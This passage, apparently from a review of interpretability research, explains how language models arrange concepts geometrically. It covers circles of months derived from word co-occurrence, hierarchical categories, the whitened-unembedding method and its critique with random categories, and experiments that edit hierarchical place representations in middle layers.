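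*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) looked for near-orthogonality by measuring the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of trained open models. It estimated how much overlap each model allows as the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups. In the first, the estimate was below 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. In the second, it was above 0.2, and the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens.

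This is only a rough check, because token embeddings are not features and they start training as random vectors, which are already nearly orthogonal. A high average could also come from one large vector that all tokens share, as when adding 3a to cat and trout raised their cosine earlier. A low average is weak evidence about related concepts, because they make up a tiny share of all pairs. In the same models, variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" have much higher cosines than unrelated tokens.

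### When concepts occur together

Real concepts are not independent. Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that were always active together and found that their arrangement depended on the number of dimensions available. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, features within each set were orthogonal, and only features from different sets overlapped. This makes sense because features interfere most when they are active at the same time. With fewer dimensions, correlated features pointed in neighboring directions. When the features were also active more often, a pair a and b merged into a single direction for (a + b)/√2, and the network no longer represented the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

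Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave the same kind of network word statistics from real text. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks of twenty lines or paragraphs and represented each chunk as a list of ones and zeros recording whether each of 10,000 common words appears in it. The network had to compress this list and then reconstruct it. Since each word is an input feature, the researchers knew the true features exactly, which is never the case in a language model.

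Their main finding is that interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. If each word has the weight 1/√2, each output is ½x₁ + ½x₂. When both words are present, each output is 1, and half of it comes from the other word. When both are absent, each output is 0. The squared weights add up to 1 for the pair, compared with 2 if each word is stored separately at full length. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared solution.

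In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The effect was more extreme for "Beatles", which the network hardly reconstructed when it was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the test chunks containing it. The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

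With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Months that are close in the calendar also appear together more often in the text, as January does with February and December compared with August. A linear decoder recovered the months, explaining 98 per cent of their variance, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.

The circle disappears in wider networks, however. In a simplified version with twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, the network learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs at six, and a separate orthogonal direction for each feature at twelve. The networks trained on Wikipedia changed in a similar way. Clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 restored them. As the width increased further, the months became nearly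 orthogonal, while the Roman numerals from one to ten still lay in an ordered shape.

The same data can produce either orthogonal features or structured subspaces, depending on the network's capacity and how training penalises its weights. One network can also contain both. It is hard to predict the geometry of a particular group of concepts in a language model because nobody knows how much capacity the model has for them.

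### Why calendar words form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives circles and curves in model representations directly from the statistics of text. Its proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

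Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory uses a normalised measure of the difference:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that attract each other, and roughly equal to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ).

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1, gives every word one coordinate, which for word i is entry i of the eigenvector times √λ. If the embedding keeps every eigenvector and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of any two word vectors equals their entry in M, so the table of co-occurrences determines the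 vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, which means the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In a made-up example with four seasons, M is 1 for a season with itself, ½ for adjacent seasons and ¼ for opposite ones.

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| winter | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
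| spring | ½ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| summer | ¼ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| autumn | ½ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (¾, 0, −¾, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ¾. The vector (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If we use these two as axes, winter is at (0.61, 0), spring at (0, 0.61), summer at (−0.61, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.61), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

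The two remaining eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2¼, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue ¼. The first gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The second moves the seasons alternately up and down by 0.25, so the circle is not quite flat in the full space.

The same happens with twelve months. Any matrix with this wrap-around symmetry has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, and its exact numbers determine only the size of each wave. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence in Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes faster waves smaller. After centring, the two largest components are the waves that complete one cycle a year, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. Further components add the ripples that researchers have seen in three-dimensional plots.

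Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year or a latitude from these curved shapes. A straight line can be approximated by a sum of waves, so a probe can approximately recover the coordinate from a suitably weighted sum of the components. The error shrinks as the probe uses more components.

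Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of language models, and found close agreement for months and years. The 48 contiguous American states don't lie on a regular grid, so the researchers had to compute the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, as they did in the trained models, though this agreement is more qualitative.

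The circle of months did not depend on how often the months occur with one another. The researchers deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia matrix and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August", and their co-occurrences are enough to place the months in order. Deleting the months' entries changes at most 144 numbers, while the seasonal pattern extends over a large part of the matrix. This makes the explanation more convincing, because the circle does not depend on a few special word pairs. However, the researchers ran the deletion test only on word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on altered text.

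The theory also leaves out context, since each word has a single vector. In a language model, the months' activations became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Pairwise statistics over the whole corpus can't account for that change.

### Why categories split from coarse to fine

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same method to categories. They measure the distance between words in WordNet, a database that links nouns in a tree of "is a" relations, such as owl to bird and bird to animal. In statistics from Wikipedia-style text, how often two words co-occur falls, on average, roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree.

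One of their examples divides organisms into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Keeping only the four most specific words gives a matrix small enough to solve by hand. Suppose M is 1 for a word with itself, ½ for two words in the same branch, and ¼ for words in different branches. The seasons example uses the same values in a different arrangement.

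| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flower | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| tree | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| bird | ¼ | ¼ | 1 | ½ |
| fish | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

Try v = (1, 1, −1, −1). The first entry of Mv is 1 + ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 1, and the others are 1, −1 and −1. So Mv = v, and the eigenvalue is 1. For v = (1, −1, 0, 0), the first entry is 1 − ½ = ½, the second is −½, and the last two are ¼ − ¼ = 0, which gives an eigenvalue of ½. The full set is:

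| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | ½ | flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | ½ | bird from fish |

Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying by √λ gives the word vectors:

flower = (0.71, 0.5, 0.5, 0)

tree = (0.71, 0.5, −0.5, 0)

bird = (0.71, −0.5, 0, 0.5)

fish = (0.71, −0.5, 0, −0.5)

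The dot product of flower and tree is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = ½, as in the matrix. An embedding with two dimensions would keep the first two coordinates, which separate plants from animals but make flower and tree coincide. Adding dimensions brings in the finer distinctions after the coarser ones because the finer ones have smaller eigenvalues.

Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for any complete binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, including trees that also contain the general words. Swapping two matching branches leaves the matrix unchanged, and this symmetry produces eigenvectors that are positive on one branch and negative on the other. The leading eigenvalue for splitting a larger subtree is never smaller than the one for splitting a subtree inside it. For all seven words in the organism tree, their fitted formula M = 1.967·exp(−1.235 × distance) gives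 leading eigenvalues of about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first eigenvector has the same sign on every word, the second splits plants from animals, and the two with equal eigenvalues split flower from tree and bird from fish.

The small example also produces right angles between general and specific concepts. If we represent "plant" by the average of flower and tree, its vector is (0.71, 0.5, 0, 0). The difference between flower and plant is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which is orthogonal to the plant vector. Park and colleagues had derived such orthogonality from assumptions about what should happen when someone changes a model's activations along a concept direction. Nava and Wyart ran the same measurement on vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula and found angles close to but not exactly 90 degrees, much as in the language model Gemma 2B.

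To test the theory more broadly, the researchers sampled binary trees of fifteen words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they compared the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with the corresponding subspace from the trained vectors. The two subspaces matched much better than with shuffled words, both in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens.

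Shuffled words are a fairly weak baseline, and the sample excluded words with several candidate senses. The result is also weaker evidence about activations in the middle layers, because unembeddings are fixed vectors, one per token, which makes them the part of a language model most like word2vec. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical arrangement may be useful to the model "but is not driven by" that usefulness. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that word statistics alone are enough to produce the arrangement. Researchers can no longer treat the right angles as a sign of a special mechanism for handling categories, but such a mechanism could still exist.

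### Distance along a curve

Whereas the co-occurrence theories start from the text, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the concept and ask what distances between activations mean. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. A set with one value is an ordinary feature that is either present or absent. Values can also lie on a tree, forming a hierarchy, or on a circle, such as days or hues. The definition covers both the one-hot and the structured picture, so which one fits a given feature has to be measured.

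Their theorem needs two assumptions. First, each value must have a different representation, and nearby values must have nearby representations. Second, the cosine between the representations of two values a small distance δ apart must be approximately 1 − cδ², for some positive constant c.

The result follows from the identity ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), which holds for vectors u and v of length 1. When u and v represent nearby values a distance δ apart, this is approximately 2cδ², so the distance between the representations is about √(2c)δ. Adding up such small steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is √(2c) times the length of the matching path through the concept. Straight-line distance may not stay proportional over longer stretches, because a curve can bend back towards itself.

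Modell and colleagues also suggest why the representation of a one-dimensional concept might span more than one dimension. A linear probe can read a value z from a simple arc. If later layers also use z² or z³, the curve has to bend into further dimensions so that linear readouts can recover those too. Modell and colleagues did not test this working hypothesis.

The researchers tested the theorem on three examples. One used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small for the years 1900 to 1999, isolated with an SAE. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so distance along the curve did not match the number of years between two dates. The researchers then measured the distance between dates on the scale log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its correlation with distance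 along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

Modelling calendar dates as an ordinary circle of 365 days gave a correlation of 0.97 in an OpenAI text embedding model. The fit was weaker for colours on a wheel of hues.

The theorem doesn't specify the distance between values, so a researcher can try another scale when one fails. That makes the 0.99 fit for years less impressive than it looks, although a logarithmic scale is simple and plausible. The estimates of distance along the curve are also fragile because they depend on linking each point to its nearest neighbours. A single wrong link can create a large shortcut, which researchers often have to remove by hand.

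The stretched years also don't fit strict translation symmetry, which would space them about evenly away from the ends. The exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues found violates Modell and colleagues' second assumption, because the cosine then falls in proportion to δ rather than δ². Keeping only the slowest few waves removes the conflict, because they form a smooth curve. In practice, Modell and colleagues usually had to project the data onto a few dimensions before the distances matched.

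### From a theorem to a trained model

The lower bounds on the number of dimensions apply most directly to real models, because they hold however a network was trained. Any model that stores features as sums, and from which linear probes can read every combination of k active features, needs at least the stated number of dimensions. Applying these bounds to a particular model requires knowing how many features it has, how many are active at once and how much error it can tolerate. The upper bounds show only that a good arrangement exists, and training might not find it.

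The co-occurrence theorems make assumptions about the text that researchers can check by counting words. They also assume that a model's vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of M, but the proof of this covers word embedding models, not language models. The match between the predicted curves and a language model's activations is therefore an empirical result that the theorems do not guarantee. It suggests that the language model has picked up the same pairwise statistics.

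A match also doesn't establish the cause, because the same shape can arise without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, and another to predict the direction from one American city to another. Every pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two of them were correlated. The first network still arranged its numbers on circles, and the second laid out 1,000 cities as a map. Both tasks require calculating with coordinates, and this alone was enough to produce the shapes.

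The networks also used these shapes. Keeping only the few dimensions that carried the coordinates lowered accuracy on the city task from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing just those dimensions lowered it to 22 per cent. The corresponding figures for the addition task were 100, 94 and 3 per cent. A circle of months in a language model could come from word statistics, from the demands of a calculation or from both. The shape alone can't show which, and only experiments that change the activations can show whether the model uses the circle to compute.

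## Measurements of categories and hierarchies

In the earlier example, the vector for cat was 2m + c₁, the sum of a mammal part, 2m, and a cat-specific part, c₁, at right angles to it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports this arrangement for hundreds of categories in trained models. Critics then found the same right angles in categories of random words, so the measured geometry needs to be compared with what chance would produce.

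### A vector for "animal"

Park and colleagues studied the end of the model, where vectors have a simple relationship to behaviour. Each token y has an output vector γ(y), called its unembedding. If λ is the final activation, the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log-odds between two tokens are λ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). Adding a vector v to the activation changes these log-odds by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the input text.

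They define a category by the words that belong to it. Adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely as a group without changing the relative probabilities among animal words or among other words. If it also raised "dog" relative to "cat", it would stand for a mixture of animal and dog. The vector must therefore have one dot product shared by all animal words and another shared by all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes the second value zero. No trained model will satisfy this exactly, so they expect some scatter around the two values.

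Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" requires the lengths of their vectors as well as the directions. Let u be the unit vector in the animal direction, and let k be the dot product of u with the vector for any animal word. The animal vector is then ku, and its dot product with the vector for any animal word is k², the squared length of ku.

### Why they whiten the output vectors

The angles between such vectors have no fixed meaning yet. As with the word embeddings earlier, transforming all the unembeddings and making a compensating change to the activations would alter the angles but not the model's behaviour.

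Park and colleagues fix the angles with the corrected dot product mentioned earlier, which makes concepts orthogonal if one can change each without the other. They call such concepts causally separable and the product a causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the unembeddings:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This transformation subtracts the vocabulary's average vector and rescales the vectors so that they have equal spread in every direction. The ordinary dot product between the g's then serves as the causal inner product.

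Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation. If two concepts have difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the cosine between the vectors is 0.8. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Whitening depends only on the spread of the vocabulary, not on whether the two concepts are separable.

### Right angles and triangles

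According to their theorem, the offset from animal to mammal is orthogonal to animal:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Let A and M be the squared lengths of the animal and mammal vectors. The offset, which is the mammal vector minus the animal vector, has a dot product of M − A with mammal words, −A with other animal words and 0 with everything else. Adding it shifts probability from other animals to mammals, so it represents the choice between them. The animal vector must not affect that choice. The causal inner product makes concepts orthogonal when changing one doesn't change the other, so the offset is orthogonal to the animal vector.

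By the same reasoning, the contrast between mammal and bird is orthogonal to animal and to the contrast between plant and animal. Successive steps down the tree, such as from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog, are also orthogonal to each other. All of this assumes that perfect category vectors exist and that the inner product is the right one.

For three sibling categories, let a, m, b and f be orthonormal and suppose that

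mammal = 3a + 2m, bird = 3a + 2b, fish = 3a + 2f.

Any two of these are 2√2 apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. Its sides, such as 2b − 2m, contain no a, so the triangle is orthogonal to the part that all animals share. The vector 2f − m − b has a dot product of 6 with both fish − mammal and fish − bird, and 0 with bird − mammal. Adding it makes fish more likely without changing the odds between birds and mammals.

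If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a line, say at 3a, 3a + m and 3a + 2m, the model could never favour mammals and fish while ruling out birds, because any vector that raised fish over bird would raise bird over mammal by the same amount. Park and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can produce every combination of probabilities for several exclusive categories, their vectors form a simplex. A simplex generalises the triangle to higher dimensions, with four corners in three dimensions, five in four, and so on.

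One-hot vectors also form a simplex, with all sides equal, so a simplex is not evidence for structured subspaces over orthogonal features. The example differs from a one-hot code in its shared term 3a, which gives each pair of siblings a cosine of 9/13.

### 957 categories from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on every WordNet category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have similar values that are far from those of other words. Results for the noun categories were largely the same in Meta's LLaMA-3 8B.

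The researchers first tested whether category vectors exist. They fitted each vector to 70 per cent of a category's words, then projected the held-out members and random words onto it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out members also fell to about 0.

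The cosines between category vectors followed the WordNet tree. Siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, as expected if both vectors include a component for animal. After shuffling, sibling vectors were nearly orthogonal.

The cosine between each parent and the offset to its child was close to 0, as the theorem predicts. It wasn't close to 0 without whitening, or when the researchers replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category. But the random-parent control is weaker than it looks, because any unrelated pair would fail the test. If two vectors p and c have equal lengths and are orthogonal, c − p has a cosine of −0.71 with p. A pair passes only if the child's vector overlaps with the parent's, which could happen merely because the child's words are also the parent's words.

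They also added the contrast between plant and animal to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. At this point in the model, however, the change in log-odds is just a dot product between two fixed vectors, so these numbers are another measure of the same geometry and not independent causal evidence.

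One control gave an awkward result. With shuffled unembeddings, the parent was still orthogonal to the offset, even though the categories had become meaningless.

### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showed how general this problem is. They ran the original code on emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five categories of about a hundred random objects each. They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. The right angles appeared in all three cases. The random categories also formed simplices, as did the animal categories with random unembeddings.

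Their explanation has two cases. In the simpler one, the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, whitening makes their vectors orthogonal and equally long, because six vectors can't otherwise have equal spread in six directions. Now invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" containing only a. If the token vectors have length 1, then

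blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a,

blegg · lant = 1/3, blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3.

So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, as the theorem predicts for animal and mammal. The critics write blegg as the plain sum a + b + c, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, but the rule for lengths supplies the missing factor of 1/3. If b and c get subcategories of their own, the three subcategories form an equilateral triangle. This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and it also explains the result with shuffled unembeddings.

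In the other case, which includes real models, there are more tokens than dimensions. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in that space typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the relations still hold approximately for arbitrary categories. Simplices are even easier to get, because three random points almost never lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a new random point almost never falls inside the shape spanned by the others.

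This second argument is looser, because whitening limits the average overlap between tokens but doesn't determine which tokens overlap. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, their average squared cosine equals the minimum given by the earlier bound for crowded spaces. A vocabulary can meet that average with every pair slightly off a right angle, or with large cosines among related words and cosines near zero elsewhere. The critique therefore explains the right angles and the simplices, but not why mammal and bird are similar when their shuffled counterparts aren't.

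The emotion words are the weakest of the three examples. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so the theorem predicts that they share an emotion part and differ in a direction orthogonal to it. The critics instead expected them to point in opposite directions. The random objects example is much harder to dismiss.

### What the controls rule out

The final version of the paper by Park and colleagues doesn't mention the critique, but one of its controls addresses part of it. They estimated each category from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine between parent and offset then moved to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to 0 with the real ones.

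The value of −0.2 is about what one would expect if all words were orthogonal and category vectors were plain averages. The dot product between the two samples' averages would then be only 0.7 times the parent's squared length, so blegg · (lant − blegg) would no longer be 0. The cosine would be −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for a child with a quarter of them.

A shuffled category's vector mostly reflects the words used to fit it, so it changes with the sample. The vector for real mammals hardly changes, because mammal words share a direction. Testing on held-out words therefore distinguishes real categories from nonsense far better than measuring angles does. In 2,048 dimensions, there is nearly always a vector that has a dot product of 1 with each of a hundred arbitrary words, but it won't generalize to other words. The original plots of animal categories, which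 the critics imitated with nonsense, showed the same words used to fit the vectors.

Even this control is better evidence for categories than for a special geometry of hierarchy. If a parent vector is the weighted average of its children's vectors, the dot products between the parent and its offsets to the children average to zero in any space, with or without whitening. The WordNet study doesn't use a plain average, but it describes its estimator as similar to one. So only departures from zero for individual children could be very informative.

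Three of the four authors have since changed their view of the underlying geometry, though not in reply to the critics. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions, and that no flat geometry can capture this. They tested an image–text model on "a black dog" and "a white dog". At the midpoint between the two activations, pictures of black-and-white dogs were more likely than at either end. Averaging the expected output vectors instead gave just a mixture of the two sets of predictions. In a flat space, the two kinds of average would be the same.

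### Does the whitening matrix matter?

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it matters which directions whitening stretches and shrinks. They took a concept direction from one language, rotated it into the space of another, and compared it with the direction measured there. They did this for 17 models and four language pairs, with and without whitening. As a control, they also whitened with a fake matrix that stretched by the same amounts but in random directions.

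Real whitening beat no whitening in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and fake whitening in 51.0 per cent (p = 0.95 for the difference). Both improved the average cosine by only about 0.001, so whitening gave no useful improvement on this task with either matrix. The causal inner product failed in this application, but the result does not refute it, since concepts could be orthogonal within a language without making it easier to move between languages.

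They also found that concept directions in activations tend to lie away from the directions in which unembeddings vary most. Taken in order of decreasing variance, the directions needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length cover 93 per cent of the vocabulary's variance on average, compared with 76 per cent for a random direction. This difference was about zero in two Llama models and reversed in OLMoE. By contrast, in all four models tested, differences between unembeddings such as queen − king were more aligned with high-variance directions than were the differences for 1,000 random word pairs.

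The causal inner product roughly implies this contrast. It matches an unembedding difference γ with the activation direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ, which shrinks the high-variance part. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the difference (3, 1) corresponds to the activation direction (1/3, 1). So the finding gives the framework some indirect support, even though the transfer test failed. It also shows that angles measured between unembeddings may not hold between activations.

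### Families of languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the same methods to four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. They represented each of the 28 language pairs by the average difference between words and their translations. To check that these directions were real, they projected each word pair's difference onto the average of the others. The projections were mostly positive for translation pairs and centred on zero for random word pairs. The signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

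Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The researchers concede that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this, so they concentrate on the exceptions, which tended to follow known relationships between languages. Some exceptions reflected spelling more than meaning. For example, German overlapped with capitalisation because German capitalises its nouns.

The four languages of each family also formed a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the direction for the family. For this result, the study did not include a comparison with random groups. The blegg example suggests that an invented family of English, Dutch, Spanish and Italian would form a similar tetrahedron, so the critique undermines this result. The exceptions are stronger evidence, because we would not expect related languages to overlap more than unrelated ones by chance. But they are evidence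 of graded similarity and don't by themselves establish a two-level hierarchy.

### Similarity without whitening

The critique has less force against measurements that don't involve whitening. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether different models represent the same concepts as similar. They placed about 300 words in the same prompts and, for each model, made tables of the similarities between the words' activations. They then compared tables from 23 models in six families, using a score that is 1 when two tables match up to scale. At matching depths, the score was above 0.7 for most pairs of models.

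If all concepts were equally dissimilar, any overlaps in the tables would be accidental, and we wouldn't expect separately trained models to share them. The researchers corrected the score for small-sample bias and calibrated it against 200 random permutations. Agreement between models was also higher with normal prompts than with scrambled ones, and higher than the models' agreement with two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe (p < 0.0001). The agreement between models is evidence against a strict one-hot picture. But models can share a pattern of similarities that isn't hierarchical, and the study didn't test for hierarchy.

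The same is true of a study of scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 such axes from the middle layers of two Llama models, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The first three principal components, the directions along which the axes vary most, explained over 45 per cent of the variance among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33 per cent in the 70-billion one. The figure would be 9 per cent for orthogonal axes and about 11 per cent for random directions in the smaller model.

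Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so differences between arbitrary words would probably overlap somewhat too. More convincing evidence comes from a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated 360 words on the same scales. The correlations between scales closely followed the cosines between the models' axes, which would not happen if the overlaps were arbitrary. These concepts share a low-dimensional subspace, but they are not nested.

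### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The whitening method works only at the model's output and only for single tokens. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers in four models, using trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they used a linear map, averaged over eight examples, to approximate how the model computes a later activation for "Japan" from the activation for "Tokyo". They then inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer. They fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others, for example testing on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents.

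The direction with the largest dot product identified the correct parent in 74 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With shuffled parents, it did so in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, but this control is weak evidence because the shuffling gave every child a wrong parent, so a method that is right 75 per cent of the time could score at most 25 per cent. Comparisons with simpler methods are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new method identified 75 per cent of parents, compared with 55 per cent for a standard linear classifier and 40 per cent for the average activation of each parent's children.

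The directions also affected the output. In the same model, replacing one parent's direction with another's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random changes of the same size.

Both scores peaked when the researchers kept 150 to 250 of the map's 4,096 dimensions. This is the size of a space shared by many parents, not the number of dimensions each concept takes. Maps fitted to one domain often identified parents in another but steered predictions poorly there, so the directions that affect predictions seem to differ between domains such as places and people.

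The paper also argues that the domains have similar shapes. It compares them using persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops appear and vanish as points are linked at increasing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and ordinary text collections. Invented hierarchies put through the same procedure would have been a better comparison, because the procedure itself may give its outputs a similar shape.

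In their most direct test of nesting, they changed only a place's country and then asked the model about its region and continent. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, both should stay the same. If it moves to Turkey, only the region should change, and if it moves to France, both should change. The table gives the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B.

| New country | Country changes | Region | Continent |
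| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same region | 42% | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Same continent, other region | 32% | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| Other continent | 30% | 56% changed | 63% changed |

This result would be expected if the direction for Japan contains parts for Eastern Asia and Asia. Swapping it for China's would keep those parts, while swapping it for France's would replace them. But a one-hot code could give a similar result if later layers looked up the continent from the new country. That explanation fits the numbers less well, because the continent changed about twice as often as the country did, but it remains possible because "Japan" may be harder to change in the model than "Asia". Results also varied between models and domains. Averaged over all domains and levels, the required changes succeeded in 30 to 45 per cent of cases.

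### Coarse and fine categories after subtracting chance

Random words also produce right angles and simplices, so neither is evidence of nesting. The best evidence from output vectors is that both broad and narrow categories generalize to words left out of the fit, and that sibling categories overlap in a way that disappears with shuffling. These results support the view that related categories share a coarse component, with finer differences added to it. The work on co-occurrence showed that word statistics alone can produce this arrangement.

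There is less evidence from the middle layers. Related concepts clearly share subspaces there, but only the experiments that edit representations of places test several levels of a hierarchy at once. Those experiments don't show whether the activation stores the continent or later layers compute it from the country. Repeating the edits while blocking the change of country in later layers would test this. If the continent still changed, the edited activation must have stored it directly.

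## Measurements of cyclic, ordered and continuous concepts

Weekdays, dates and years have a natural order, unlike categories such as "mammal" and "bird", and a model could store that order in the positions of its activations. Researchers have found that activations for such ordered concepts form circles and curves in several language models. There is good evidence that some of these concepts take up more than one dimension, but it is much harder to show that a model uses the shape to calculate.

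### Tests for a feature that needs a plane

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that are independent or never occur together. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers turned each condition into a score.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits of information that one coordinate provides about the other. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie very close to a single line. A high share suggests that the plane combines simpler features that are active on different inputs. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

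If seven equally common points are evenly spaced on a circle, no line passes close to more than two of them, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the separability index is about 1.95 bits. The weekdays in GPT-2 small had a mixture index of 0.48 and a separability index of 0.95 bits. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most groups of features in GPT-2 have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. The weekdays therefore stand out much more for their separability than for their mixture index.

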